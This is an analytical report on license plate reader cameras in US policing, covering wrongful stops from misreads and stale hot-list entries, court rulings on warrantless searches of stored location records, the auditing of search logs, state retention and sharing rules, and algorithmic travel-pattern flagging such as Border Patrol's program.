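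These figures are rough. The software lets an officer choose one outcome from a menu and records "no action taken" if the officer chooses nothing, which may account for most of the 4,575 alerts in that category. The inspector general warned that the data were neither complete nor accurate, and the categories add up to more than the total. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treats all 161 as wrongful stops. The inspector general did not go that far, and some of the cars may have been parked. The police replied that such errors generally happen because other agencies or owners are slow to clear a plate.

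Los Angeles let its Flock contract expire after the review, although the 161 cases came from Axon cameras. A different brand of camera wouldn't have prevented them. If the example of a million reads had the same ratio of outdated listings to recovered cars as Los Angeles, there would be about 22 alerts for cars that were no longer stolen, in addition to the 46 true alerts. Officers who checked every plate perfectly would catch all 70 misreads but still stop those 22 drivers.

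### Counting the wrongful stops

Nobody keeps an official national count of wrongful stops. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) found at least 27 cases since 2018 in press reports and court records, as of July 20, 2026. Its list later grew to 36 entries, the newest from September. Not every entry can be counted as a wrongful stop, because one is Roseville, where police say no misread led to a stop.

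Machine error accounted for about a third of the 27 cases. In the rest, officers entered the wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed them. This split understates the officers' role, because a misread leads to a stop only if an officer also fails to read the plate. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at people before discovering the mistake. That share is probably higher than for wrongful stops in general, because reporters and lawyers are more likely to hear about stops at gunpoint. But guns are common in stops that follow alerts. In Los Angeles, officers used high-risk tactics, which generally involve drawn weapons, in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrest.

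The institute is surely right that 27 is an undercount. Its claim that Flock's cameras make over a billion inaccurate readings a month is less well supported. Flock says its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates, and the institute applied the other 7 percent to 20 billion monthly reads to get 1.4 billion. This works only if the software misread those 7 percent. If the cameras failed to capture those plates at all, they produced no reads that could be inaccurate.

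In its guide for buyers, *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-Grade LPR*, Flock advises police to ask vendors for separate capture and character-reading rates. Flock reports rates of over 98 percent for capture, over 96 percent for reading characters and over 97 percent for identifying the state. Red Banyan takes the 96 percent to apply to each character, in which case only about 75 percent of seven-character plates would be fully correct (0.96 to the seventh power). That would mean 5 billion misreads a month. If the 96 percent applies to whole plates, the number is at most 800 million. The institute's figure of a billion is therefore plausible but unproven, and only Flock could settle the question, by publishing how it measured its rates.

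The company also says that users flag only nine of every million alerts as inaccurate. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* couldn't verify this. Even if true, the figure counts only the mistakes officers report, and a busy officer who sees that the plate is wrong may drive on without reporting it. Roseville alone had 1,011 misread alerts in two years. At nine per million, it would take about 112 million alerts to produce that many misreads.

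IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, could help with this, but it reported in *Flock Retracts False Statement About IPVM, Explains Position* that Flock had repeatedly refused to sell it cameras, even at full price.

### Three stops at gunpoint

In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam and her family. Officers pointed guns at them and made them, including Gilliam's six-year-old daughter, lie face down on hot pavement. According to CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*, police had matched her Colorado plate to a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana. The Institute for Justice lists the case as a misread of a minivan's plate, while *The Human Toll of ALPR Errors* (2025), from the campaign site Ban the Cams, says the motorcycle had a different plate.

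The difference matters for fixing the software. If the number was the same, the cameras may have read every character correctly, and the mistake was ignoring the state. It matters much less for judging the officers, who could have seen in either case that the vehicle wasn't a motorcycle. The city settled for $1.9 million in 2024.

In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 as a 2 on the plate of Brandon Upchurch's red Dodge Ram, and the software flagged the truck as stolen. Officers stopped him at gunpoint, one of them set a police dog on him, and he spent several hours in jail. Police charged him with obstructing official business and resisting arrest, according to Briefly's *A $7.5 billion cop-tech darling runs headfirst into human consequences*. Both charges depended on his behavior during a stop that officers should not have made. Authorities dismissed them after confirming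 that the plates were legitimate and he owned the truck, and he received a $35,000 settlement, according to da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*.

The same misread had happened near Kansas City in 2014, when a plate reader turned a 7 into a 2 and police stopped a BMW while looking for a stolen Oldsmobile (AI Incident Database, *Incident 246*). In Española, New Mexico, in 2023, the software read a 2 as a 7, and police handcuffed a 12-year-old girl. A department could train its officers to double-check any alert that depends on a 2 or a 7.

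In February 2026, a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread one digit on the plate of a couple's SUV. Officers ordered the two out at gunpoint and handcuffed them while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back. Several minutes later the officers realized their mistake. As they took the handcuffs off, one explained that the cameras "hit license plates" and weren't "completely perfect". Ben Green worried that human oversight would lead agencies to blame the person at the screen, but here an officer blamed the camera. The alert amounted to a de facto decision, even though officers carried out the stop and could have read the plate themselves.

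### When police have no plate

Some of the worst cases don't involve a plate. In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and searched Flock's records by the car's appearance. The search returned a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away during the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail. In Volusia County, Florida, a driver spent 13 days in jail after police confused the driver's car with one at the scene of a fatal crash. In Atlanta in 2024, Ladavius McNair, a doctoral student, spent 30 days in jail after police misidentified him as the suspect in a road rage shooting.

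Police had no listed plate to compare with the car's, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped. They needed a fact that separates one red Alfa Romeo from another, and in San Diego the time and place of the crime would have been enough. A match on make and color can suggest whom to investigate, but it is very weak evidence for an arrest.

### What courts expect of the officer

The leading case on unverified alerts is *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided in 2014. One night in 2009, a camera on a San Francisco patrol car misread a digit on the plate of Denise Green's Lexus, producing the number of a stolen GMC truck. The photograph was too blurry to read, but the officers radioed the camera's number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that a plate with that number was stolen. A sergeant who heard the call got behind Green's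 car and organized a high-risk stop without reading her whole plate. Officers pointed guns at her, made her kneel and handcuffed her.

Several people took part in the check, and none compared the listed number with the car's plate. The dispatcher's confirmation was accurate, but it was about another vehicle. A trial judge ruled for the city, but the appeals court reversed. San Francisco's police knew the readers made mistakes and trained officers that an alert alone didn't justify a stop. A jury could therefore find that the sergeant had no reasonable suspicion, because he could have read the plate and didn't. The court also left it to a jury to decide whether the guns and handcuffs had turned the stop into an arrest without probable cause, and whether the force was excessive.

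In *Kansas v. Glover*, the revoked-license case, one database record was enough to justify the stop, but the officer had matched that record to the truck in front of him, which the San Francisco sergeant hadn't done. The Supreme Court added that a record would not be enough if, for example, the officer knew that the registered owner was in his mid-sixties but saw a driver in her mid-twenties. By the same reasoning, officers shouldn't rely on a listing that describes a motorcycle when the vehicle they see is a car.

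Read together, the two rulings set a fairly low bar. An officer who reads the plate, compares the vehicle and confirms the listing will usually have reasonable suspicion, even if the car turns out not to be stolen. The driver may then have a weak legal claim, at least over the stop itself, although drawn guns can still be excessive force. So the courts protect people best against misreads, and least against the outdated listings behind the mistakes in Oak Park and Los Angeles. (Whether evidence found in such a stop is admissible is a separate matter, which turns partly on the good-faith exception.)

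Montana, Virginia, Washington and Kentucky require officers by statute to verify an alert before acting on it, according to Red Banyan, while California doesn't. Los Angeles police policy requires only that staff "attempt to verify" records before an investigative stop, so an officer can comply even if the attempt fails.

### Whether the cameras help

Police have had successes with license plate readers. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) reports that the technology supported 208 arrests and the recovery of 223 stolen vehicles in 2024. It also helped officers find a missing man with dementia and investigate a third of the city's 35 homicides, four of which the department says it wouldn't otherwise have solved. In *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*, the City of Raleigh, North Carolina, credits Flock with helping to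 clear 134 cases in 2025, 92 of them by arrest.

These numbers don't show what would have happened without the cameras. Some of the cars would have turned up anyway, and detectives might have solved some of the cases from other evidence. San Diego's officers ran more than 140,000 searches to contribute to 294 cases, about one case for every 480 searches. Flock makes a much larger claim in *Not all LPRs are created equal*, that police solve 20 percent of US crime with its product, but gives no method. Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, who oversaw a study of Flock's benefits, later told 404 Media that police departments' data are "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistical analysis (*Researcher Who Oversaw Flock Surveillance Study Now Has Concerns About It*).

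Controlled evidence is scarce and mostly old. In a 2011 experiment, the criminologist Cynthia Lum and colleagues randomly assigned patrols with plate readers to some of the crime hot spots in two neighboring Virginia jurisdictions and found no detectable effect on crime. That trial used a few readers on patrol cars, so today's dense networks of fixed cameras might still deter crime. It also measured only crime, while the strongest case for the cameras is that they help police find a particular car.

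License plate alerts help police find cars only if officers are free to respond. Oakland's Flock cameras sent more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, over 620,000 of them about stolen cars or plates, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. The department left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because it couldn't respond to them. Officers who get that many alerts have little time to check each one. A department in this position could turn its alerts on in randomly chosen districts or weeks, then compare recovered cars, arrests and mistaken stops with the alerts on and off. The comparison would show what the alerts add and how much they harm innocent drivers.

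## Controlling searches of stored travel records

A search of stored travel records begins when an officer picks a car and looks up where it has been, whereas an alert begins when a camera reads a listed plate. The officer's reason for searching matters more here than wrong alerts do, and usually nobody else has to approve the search. The driver doesn't know about it and can't object. Control therefore has to come from rules that limit searches in advance, or from a log that somebody reads afterward.

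### What an officer types and what comes back

*Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, describes how police in Norfolk search the records from their 176 Flock cameras. An officer logs in on a website or phone app and enters a full or partial plate number, a description of the vehicle, or both. The description can include make, type, color and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers. The officer can also retrieve everything one camera photographed during a chosen period, without entering a plate number or description. Each result shows where and when a car was photographed.

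Norfolk's cameras photographed the cars of two residents who sued the city, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, about 475 and 325 times respectively in four and a half months. The city said those totals included duplicates taken seconds apart. If only full plate matches are counted, the cameras recorded each car two or three times a day, which put both among the 5 percent of vehicles with the most matches. On days with more than one match, the sightings were on average 45 to 50 minutes and roughly three miles apart.

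An officer's search can also cover cameras that other parties own. Norfolk police could see pictures from 43 more cameras that third parties ran in the city. The Illinois State Police upload their pictures to LEARN, a database that pools plate records from across the country. The state's cameras made 141,617,104 detections in one month of 2024, according to Brennan (2026), the federal appeals court's opinion on the network in *Scholl v. Illinois State Police*. The Liberty Justice Center (2024), which represents the drivers who sued over the network, said that 350 to 450 million Illinois detections were on file at any one time.

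A city that shares its records can lose track of who is searching them. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that police around the country searched the records of Syracuse, New York, 4.4 million times. In Gig Harbor, Washington, a council member who had heard that nearby Puyallup belonged to 593 networks asked the police chief what would keep Puyallup from passing Gig Harbor's data to all of them.

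The log of these searches typically shows who searched and when, the plate or description, how many cameras the search covered, and the reason the officer typed. It doesn't show what the officer knew at the time or did with the results. It may also miss some lookups. When Illinois police add a plate to the hot list, the LEARN software flags past matches in its stored detections, so an officer can get a car's history without running a search. An auditor should read the hot-list entries along with the search log.

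### How to audit a search log

San Diego police ran more than 140,000 searches in 2024, too many for anyone to check one by one. An auditor can draw a random sample, ask for the case behind each search, and look for the searched plate in the case file. A case number isn't enough, because an officer can type a real number from an unrelated case. The auditor can also compare the time stamps, since a case opened after the search can't have been the reason for it.

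These invented entries show what to look for.

| Reason typed | Search | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| "Burglary 26-1184" | One plate, last 3 days, city cameras | Looks for the plate in the case file, and passes the search if it is there |
| "investigation" | One plate, last 30 days, all shared cameras | Asks for a case number, and counts the search as unsupported if there is none |
| "26-0917" | The same plate 41 times in six weeks | Checks whether the plate is in that file and who owns the car |
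| "assist other agency" | One plate, cameras in 30 states | Finds out which agency asked, for what offense, and whether state law allows it |

The auditor should also ask whether the size of the search fits the reason. A burglary last Tuesday may justify looking at that day's traffic near the house, but it doesn't explain why an officer needed a month of somebody's travel records from six states.

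Suppose a department ran 10,000 searches last year and the auditor draws 300 at random. If 30 have no matching case, the best estimate is that 10 percent of all searches lack one, and the true share is probably between 7 and 14 percent. That estimate is precise enough to show a city council whether officers take the reason field seriously.

A random sample is much worse at finding a stalker. If one officer used 20 of the 10,000 searches to follow an ex-wife, each of the 20 has a 3 percent chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.97 to the twentieth power, or about 54 percent. The auditor should therefore also sort the entire log by plate and by user to find plates that one officer searched repeatedly. Comparing the searched plates with those of employees and people they have lived with would catch more.

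Outsiders may not be able to do any of this. Illinois exempts plate-reader data, including information derived from analyzing it, from its public records law. The state police cited that exemption in response to a 2024 request, according to a letter from the Illinois Attorney General.

### What audits and reporters have found

California's state auditor examined four agencies in 2020: the Los Angeles and Fresno police and the sheriffs of Marin and Sacramento counties. None of them had audited its staff's searches of license plate records, so although the auditor didn't find widespread stalking, it could have gone unnoticed. Los Angeles alone held 320 million images, and 99.9 percent of them showed vehicles that weren't on a hot list when photographed.

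Vague reasons are probably the most common problem. The public broadcaster WHRO reported in April 2026 that Virginia police often searched plate records for vague reasons. Reason magazine cites that investigation and also describes a sheriff's deputy in Oklahoma who typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" before pulling up a driver's history. An officer who types "investigation" may have a good case, but nobody can tell from the log. A supervisor who accepts such entries gives up the only check on these searches.

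Some officers have used plate readers to track people they knew. The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, searched his ex-girlfriend's plate 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times over about four months in 2023. Sorting the search log by plate would have put both cars near the top, but someone other than the chief would have had to check it. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, refers to numerous reports of officers using plate readers to stalk women. The true number is unknown because the known cases are mostly those in which the victim became suspicious or the officer was careless.

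Searches for other agencies are harder to judge, because the person running the search may be following orders and the search may be legal where that person works. In May 2025, a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,000 cameras nationwide, including some in Illinois and Washington, where abortion is legal, for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. According to Sanders, Sheriff Adam King said her family feared she would bleed to death and deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. EFF later reported that deputies had opened a death investigation into the fetus and asked prosecutors about charging her. The public learned of the search because the officer had logged the reason plainly, that the woman had had an abortion. If the officer had typed "investigation", the search might have gone unnoticed.

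Immigration searches work similarly. Local officers have run national searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), so an agency without its own access can get the records by asking a friendly officer. In Evanston, Illinois, at least seven ICE searches had included the city's records despite a state law against sharing with ICE, and the police then cut off all out-of-state access. Police in Richmond, Virginia, stopped sharing their records with the ATF, the federal firearms bureau, after learning that it had made immigration-related searches. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had earlier told Vice News that the company couldn't keep police from using its cameras this way where state law allowed it. Stanley replies that a town can't stop them either if its records are open to the whole country.

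State officials in Illinois checked the vendor as well as the police. Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias began a review after the Texas search reached Illinois cameras. In August 2025 he announced that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois records, violating a state law that bars sharing them for immigration enforcement. Flock paused its pilot programs with federal agencies. An audit by one police department could easily have missed this access, because the department would have checked its own officers' searches, while the federal agency got its access through Flock.

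### The Supreme Court's two rulings on location records

Audits check for misuse after a search, while a warrant requirement would make police get a judge's approval first. Whether the Constitution requires a warrant depends mainly on two Supreme Court decisions about phones.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies got a suspect's phone records from his wireless carriers without a warrant. The records showed which cell towers his phone had connected to, an average of 101 times a day, and placed him within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of these records. It said people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", even though others can see many of them. Before the digital age, following somebody for weeks cost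 so much that police rarely did it. Phone records made it cheap. They also covered everyone, so police could trace trips a person made before becoming a suspect.

The government usually wins cases about business records under the third-party doctrine, by which people who voluntarily give information to a company generally lose their expectation of privacy in it. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court refused to extend that doctrine to phone location records. It did not decide whether obtaining less than a week of those records counts as a search.

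The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question for phones in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Google's records located a phone to within about 20 meters roughly every two minutes. The government argued that two hours of these records was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, replied that two hours can reveal a trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally. More fundamentally, she wrote, Fourth Amendment protection doesn't start only when an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who barely opens a front door and sees nothing but the rug has still searched the house. She thought this made even more sense when police can choose a short slice from "an all-encompassing database".

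Plate records share some of these features. They cover everyone who drives past a camera, they show past movements, and an officer can search them in seconds. But they show a car only where there is a camera, and they don't track the driver indoors. Judges now disagree about which of these facts matters most.

### Two rulings on about 50 sightings

In May 2026, Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed Melisa Kyle's car, which had a California plate. He searched Flock's national database and got about 50 sightings of the car in several states over a month. He stopped her, searched the database further and questioned her about her travels, then searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, writes that Alaniz saw the car change lanes without signaling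 before the search, but Reason says that he hadn't yet witnessed any violation when he typed "traffic violation". An auditor would want the time stamps and any video to settle which account is right.

On October 1, Judge Sara Hill ruled in *United States v. Kyle* that Alaniz had needed a warrant, and she excluded the drugs. In her view, plate readers become a constitutional problem when police can passively record where people go over an extended period and use the record for any purpose at any time. She accepted that the cameras reveal less than a phone does, but she rejected the government's argument that cars travel in plain view, since phones also "move in public places". She called the search an example of "indiscriminate mass surveillance".

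The Norfolk judge, Mark Davis, had reached the opposite conclusion in January, five months before *Chatrie*. He compared the cameras with a Baltimore program in which planes photographed about 90 percent of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day and police kept the pictures for 45 days. The federal appeals court for Virginia and Maryland, the Fourth Circuit, held in 2021 that looking through those pictures without a warrant was a search. Davis wrote that Norfolk's system was more like one of those aerial photographs under a black sheet of paper with 75 holes in it, because its 176 cameras stand in 75 clusters across 66 square miles. The cameras couldn't show where most trips began or ended. The phone records in *Carpenter* also held 30 to 50 times as many location points a day as the cameras had for Schmidt or Arrington. Davis concluded that police surveillance by plate reader could become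 too intrusive someday, but "not today".

The two judges considered roughly the same amount of data. At two or three matches a day, a search of Norfolk's 21 days of records would have returned 42 to 63 sightings of either plaintiff, and Kyle's search returned about 50. Davis compared that amount with what a phone would have shown, while Hill looked at how long a period the data covered and how easily the deputy got it. Kyle's sightings stretched across several states, while the Norfolk plaintiffs challenged one city's cameras. But a record of long trips shows less about daily habits than two or three sightings a day around town, so the wider area doesn't make Kyle's the obviously stronger case.

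Another difference is that police had searched for Kyle, whereas Norfolk police had never looked up Schmidt or Arrington outside the lawsuit. The two drivers therefore had to challenge the collection of the pictures. Parsi (2026), in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, argues that Davis was wrong to suggest that pictures nobody looks at reveal nothing. She argues that the harm starts when police build a database that can trace anyone's past movements, because someone can later misuse or steal it. That is a good reason to delete the pictures sooner, but it is harder to win with as a constitutional argument, because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned police obtaining records that companies had collected for their own purposes.

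The rule about who can sue leaves a gap for people who are never charged. A driver like Kyle learns of a search because prosecutors charge her, and she can then ask a judge to suppress the evidence. An ex-girlfriend whom a police chief looked up 164 times gets no such hearing, and she can't challenge a search she doesn't know about. For people like her, the search log may be the only protection.

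### How other judges have ruled

Most judges have agreed with Davis. In *Reason*, law professor Orin Kerr describes *United States v. Riley*, the first ruling on the question after *Chatrie* that he knew of. Police investigating two kidnappings had searched camera records from two California cities and got four pictures of the defendant's car from each. The judge found that eight pictures couldn't give police a detailed log of his movements. That result is consistent with *Kyle*, because eight pictures connected to two known crimes differ greatly from a month of travel records searched without a particular crime in mind.

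The day after *Kyle*, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit claiming that San Jose's plate readers violated the state constitution. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis wrote that each picture gives only "a snapshot" of a car on a public road, and that the system collects nothing unless a person drives past a camera. He declined to rule on what Flock's cameras might be able to do in the future.

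State judges have mostly ruled the same way. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* cites a Washington appeals court that found the comparison with GPS tracking "uncompelling". The company has an obvious interest in the question, but Davis cited a 2025 ruling from New York that collected the earlier cases and found that nearly every court had allowed such searches.

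It is less clear how much weight those earlier cases carry after *Chatrie*. Many of them, like the Norfolk ruling, compared the number of sightings with the number of phone pings, and the Supreme Court has now said that the amount of information doesn't decide whether the Fourth Amendment applies. A judge can still answer that this principle protects only what is private to begin with, such as a home or a phone, and not a plate on a public road. Even before *Chatrie*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the matter "close and difficult" in *United States v. Sturdivant*.

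### Why a middle rule is hard to write

Kerr argues in the Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026) that judges won't find a comfortable rule between requiring a warrant for every lookup of a car's past movements and requiring none, though many people would like one. In his view, such a lookup is either always a search or never one while the car is on public roads. He thinks both positions are coherent and that courts will drift toward one or the other.

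He objects to a middle rule on practical grounds. If the answer depends on how many cameras a town has, police can stay just under the limit. If it depends on combining pictures from different cameras, nobody can say how many pictures it takes. Judges would also have to explain when piecing facts together, which used to count as good detective work, became a constitutional violation.

*Kyle* raises another problem with a rule based on the number of results, because an officer would learn whether he needed a warrant only after he had run the search. Alaniz couldn't know until the results came back whether he would get two sightings or 50. A rule based on the number of days requested would work better, because the officer chooses that number himself. A judge could, for example, require a warrant for more than 48 hours of records. But *Chatrie* rejected an exemption from the warrant requirement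 for a few hours of phone records, so it would be awkward for a judge to create one for cars.

So far, judges have not moved to the extremes, as Kerr predicts they will. The court in Hill objected to searches over an extended period, but not to every search. The courts in Davis and Lewis left room for a different answer if the cameras multiply. All three decisions fall between the extremes without defining the line, so they give police little help in deciding whether to ask for a warrant. Kerr is probably right that this middle position can't last once the appeals courts have to write rules for whole regions.

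### What the appeals courts have decided

On December 7, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled that Illinois's collection of pictures on its expressways isn't a search. Chief Judge Michael Brennan reasoned that drivers must display their plates and that the cameras don't reveal the whole of anyone's movements. The panel did not decide whether police conduct a search when they retrieve the stored pictures. The trial judge had ruled that the two drivers who sued could challenge only the collection.

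The ruling is therefore narrower than it may sound. *Isabel's afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026), a digest of Illinois news, quotes the passage in which the panel also said its ruling did not cover denser networks, cameras on residential streets, longer retention or access to a nationwide pool of other agencies' records. The deputy in *Kyle* used such a pool. A police lawyer in Chicago can cite the decision to defend the cameras, but not a search like the one in Tulsa.

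The Fourth Circuit has the appeal in the Norfolk case, and the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, heard argument on the same question in October 2026. Neither appears to have ruled by early December. The Fourth Circuit's decision will be more interesting because it has to reconcile 75 clusters of cameras with the court's own ruling on the Baltimore planes. The Eleventh Circuit heard a plate-reader case on July 29 and hadn't decided it by mid-September. A ruling there would bind Judge Lewis, because Alabama is in that circuit. *Kyle* binds no other judge. Flock expects an appeal to overturn it, but Oklahoma authorities hadn't said in early October whether they would file one.

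### State rules on retention and sharing

A legislature can pick a number, which Kerr thinks judges can't do comfortably. Nobody expects a statute to explain why records should be kept for 21 days rather than 25. The number matters because it limits how much one search can return. At Norfolk's rate of two or three matches a day, a frequently photographed driver would leave the following record.

| Rule | How long police keep pictures | Sightings on file |
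|---|---|---|
| Virginia law since July 2025 | 21 days | 42 to 63 |
| Norfolk's earlier practice | 30 days | 60 to 90 |
| Illinois State Police policy | 90 days | 180 to 270 |
| Limit in Illinois's expressway camera law | 120 days | 240 to 360 |

Illinois drivers who stay off the expressways would leave fewer sightings, so the last two rows are useful only for comparing the rules. New Hampshire has long required police to delete a picture within three minutes unless the plate matches a wanted vehicle. Police there can still get alerts, but they have almost no stored records to search. Detectives therefore can't look up which cars passed a murder scene last week, which is the use that police defend most strongly.

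Deletion rules also have exceptions. Illinois lets police keep images relevant to an investigation or a pending trial. Norfolk's 21-day limit doesn't apply to pictures an officer has already downloaded, so an auditor should ask where the downloads go and who deletes them.

Some states also limit the purpose of a search. Illinois's expressway law allows police to retrieve pictures for offenses such as carjacking, vehicle theft, terrorism and forcible felonies. But it also allows retrieval "to facilitate highway safety and incident management", which could cover a great deal, perhaps even an unsignaled lane change. The Liberty Justice Center objects that officers can search without a warrant or any particular level of suspicion. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3816*, would allow plate data to be used only for listed purposes, such as checking plates against missing-person alerts.

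Virginia's law lets Norfolk share its pictures only with other police in Virginia, and California's attorney general reads that state's law as barring local police from sharing with federal or out-of-state agencies. These rules stop nationwide searches like the one that found Kyle and the one Texas deputies ran. They don't stop a Virginia officer from typing in a plate because a federal agent phoned and asked. To catch such a search, a department would have to make officers record on whose behalf they are searching, and refuse "assist other agency" as an answer.

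A legislature can also decide whether police may have the cameras at all. An Oklahoma state court suppressed evidence from plate scanners two years before *Kyle*, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024). Tom Gann, the legislator who publicized the decision, said state law already prohibited the round-the-clock scanning that towns were buying from Flock. Even so, Alaniz was able to search Flock's national database in Tulsa County in 2026.

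## Judging stops that software prompted

An officer who looks up a car's past movements has already chosen the car, even if for a poor reason. With pattern analysis, the software selects the car, so police may pull over a driver whom no victim has reported and no officer has noticed. A reviewer can examine only the facts behind the software's flag, and police often leave those out of the file.

### How software flags a route

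In March 2022, police in Westchester County, New York, stopped David Zayas because of where his car had been. They used software from Rekor that, according to DailyAI, tracks every car by plate, color and model for as long as police keep the data. The software searched 1.6 billion plate records that cameras across the state had collected over two years. It found that Zayas's car had made nine trips from Massachusetts to various parts of New York between October 2020 and August 2021, according to the Forbes report cited in Slashdot's *AI Watches Millions of Cars and Tells Cops*. Prosecutors said that the trips followed routes known for drug trafficking and that the stays were conspicuously short. Officers found 112 grams of crack cocaine, a pistol and $34,000 in cash.

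Zayas's lawyer, Ben Gold, asked the court to suppress the evidence, arguing that the camera network "invades society's reasonable expectation of privacy". Zayas pleaded guilty, so no jury heard how the software had selected him.

The software flagged Zayas correctly, but a reviewer can't judge it without knowing how many other cars it flagged. Many people regularly drive from Massachusetts to New York for short stays. Suppose that 100 of the million cars on a road network carry drugs. A profile that matches 80 of those 100 and only 1 percent of the other cars would flag 80 smugglers and 9,999 innocent drivers. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct because smugglers, like wanted cars, are rare.

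Flock began selling similar features in 2025. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, describes three of them. Multi-State Insights alerts police when "suspect vehicles" turn up in several states. Convoy Search finds cars that cameras often record together, and another search finds cars that have been at several chosen places. A detective could sensibly use the last one, for example, to find a car that was near all four of a series of burglaries, because the search starts from known crimes and narrows down who was nearby.

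The alert for travel in several states is an ordinary alert if police have already named the car. It's harder to defend if the software picks the car because of its travel, since the travel is then the only reason to suspect the driver. Stanley reads Flock's announcement as describing the second kind of alert, and points out that nobody outside the company knows the algorithm's logic or error rate.

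### The Border Patrol program

The largest known program of this kind belongs to the US Border Patrol. Tau and Burke (2025) describe it in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation based on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of records. The agency monitors millions of drivers through its own cameras, some of them hidden in traffic barrels, and through readers owned by local police, private companies and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). An algorithm looks for "abnormal" routes, and the agency also considers whether a driver is avoiding a checkpoint. The agency has treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. The reporters couldn't determine how the algorithm defines an abnormal route or a quick turnaround.

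An agent then reviews the flag and may ask local police to stop the car. Officers call this a whisper, intel or wall stop. The officer tells the driver the stop is for speeding, a tinted window or a dangling air freshener, then asks about the trip.

The agent and the local officer are two human checks on paper, but the officer usually knows less than the agent and may have a reason to go along. A federal grant program, Operation Stonegarden, pays for local plate readers and for officers' overtime on Border Patrol's priorities. In 2025, Congress allotted it $450 million over four years, up from $342 million in the previous four.

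Nobody has published how many drivers the program has stopped or how often police found anything. A former agent in California told the reporters that he found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successes based on plate patterns alone. Both may be telling the truth. In the example of a million cars, 85 percent of flags would be right only if the profile matched no more than about 14 innocent drivers, instead of 9,999. An agent who pursued only the most promising flags might reach 85 percent, but then most of the credit would belong to the agent rather than the program.

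US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, says a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" governs its plate readers, but it won't discuss how it uses them. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that Senator Edward Markey wrote to the agency after the investigation to ask for details.

### Alek Schott's drive home

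The records behind a flag can be accurate and still point to the wrong person. In March 2022, federal agents knew that Alek Schott had driven from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, slept at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, and met a female colleague there in the morning before the two drove to a business meeting. He was on a work trip. A better camera wouldn't have helped him, because the agents drew the wrong conclusion from accurate records.

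At Border Patrol's request, Deputy Joel Babb of the Bexar County sheriff's office pulled Schott over near San Antonio, supposedly for drifting out of his lane. Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) describes the stop using the court complaint and the video. Babb questioned Schott in the police car for ten minutes, then said his unit didn't write traffic tickets and was looking for drug and human smuggling. Schott refused to let him search the truck.

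Babb called for a drug dog, which took 20 minutes to arrive. The handler's body camera shows him gesturing upward just before the dog reacted, and Schott's lawyers say he was probably signaling the dog to alert. Officers then spent about 40 minutes searching the truck. They found food wrappers, clothes, work gear and car seats, according to the Institute for Justice's *Lawsuit* (2023). Babb told Schott that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens".

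Babb could have turned down the request, but he had almost nothing to judge it by. He testified that federal agents watch travel patterns and "have a lot of toys over there". At the roadside, Schott gave him an ordinary explanation, and Babb replied that the story didn't add up. Once the flag reached Babb, nothing Schott said could end the stop, so the flag was a de facto decision, at least in this case.

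Schott's dashcam showed that he had stayed in his lane. When he complained to the sheriff's office, it told him to file a lawsuit, and he did. On September 28, 2026, a federal jury found Bexar County liable. The verdict centered on evidence that the traffic violation had not occurred and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom, according to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026). The policy finding matters because, under federal civil rights law, a county isn't liable just because one deputy broke the rules.

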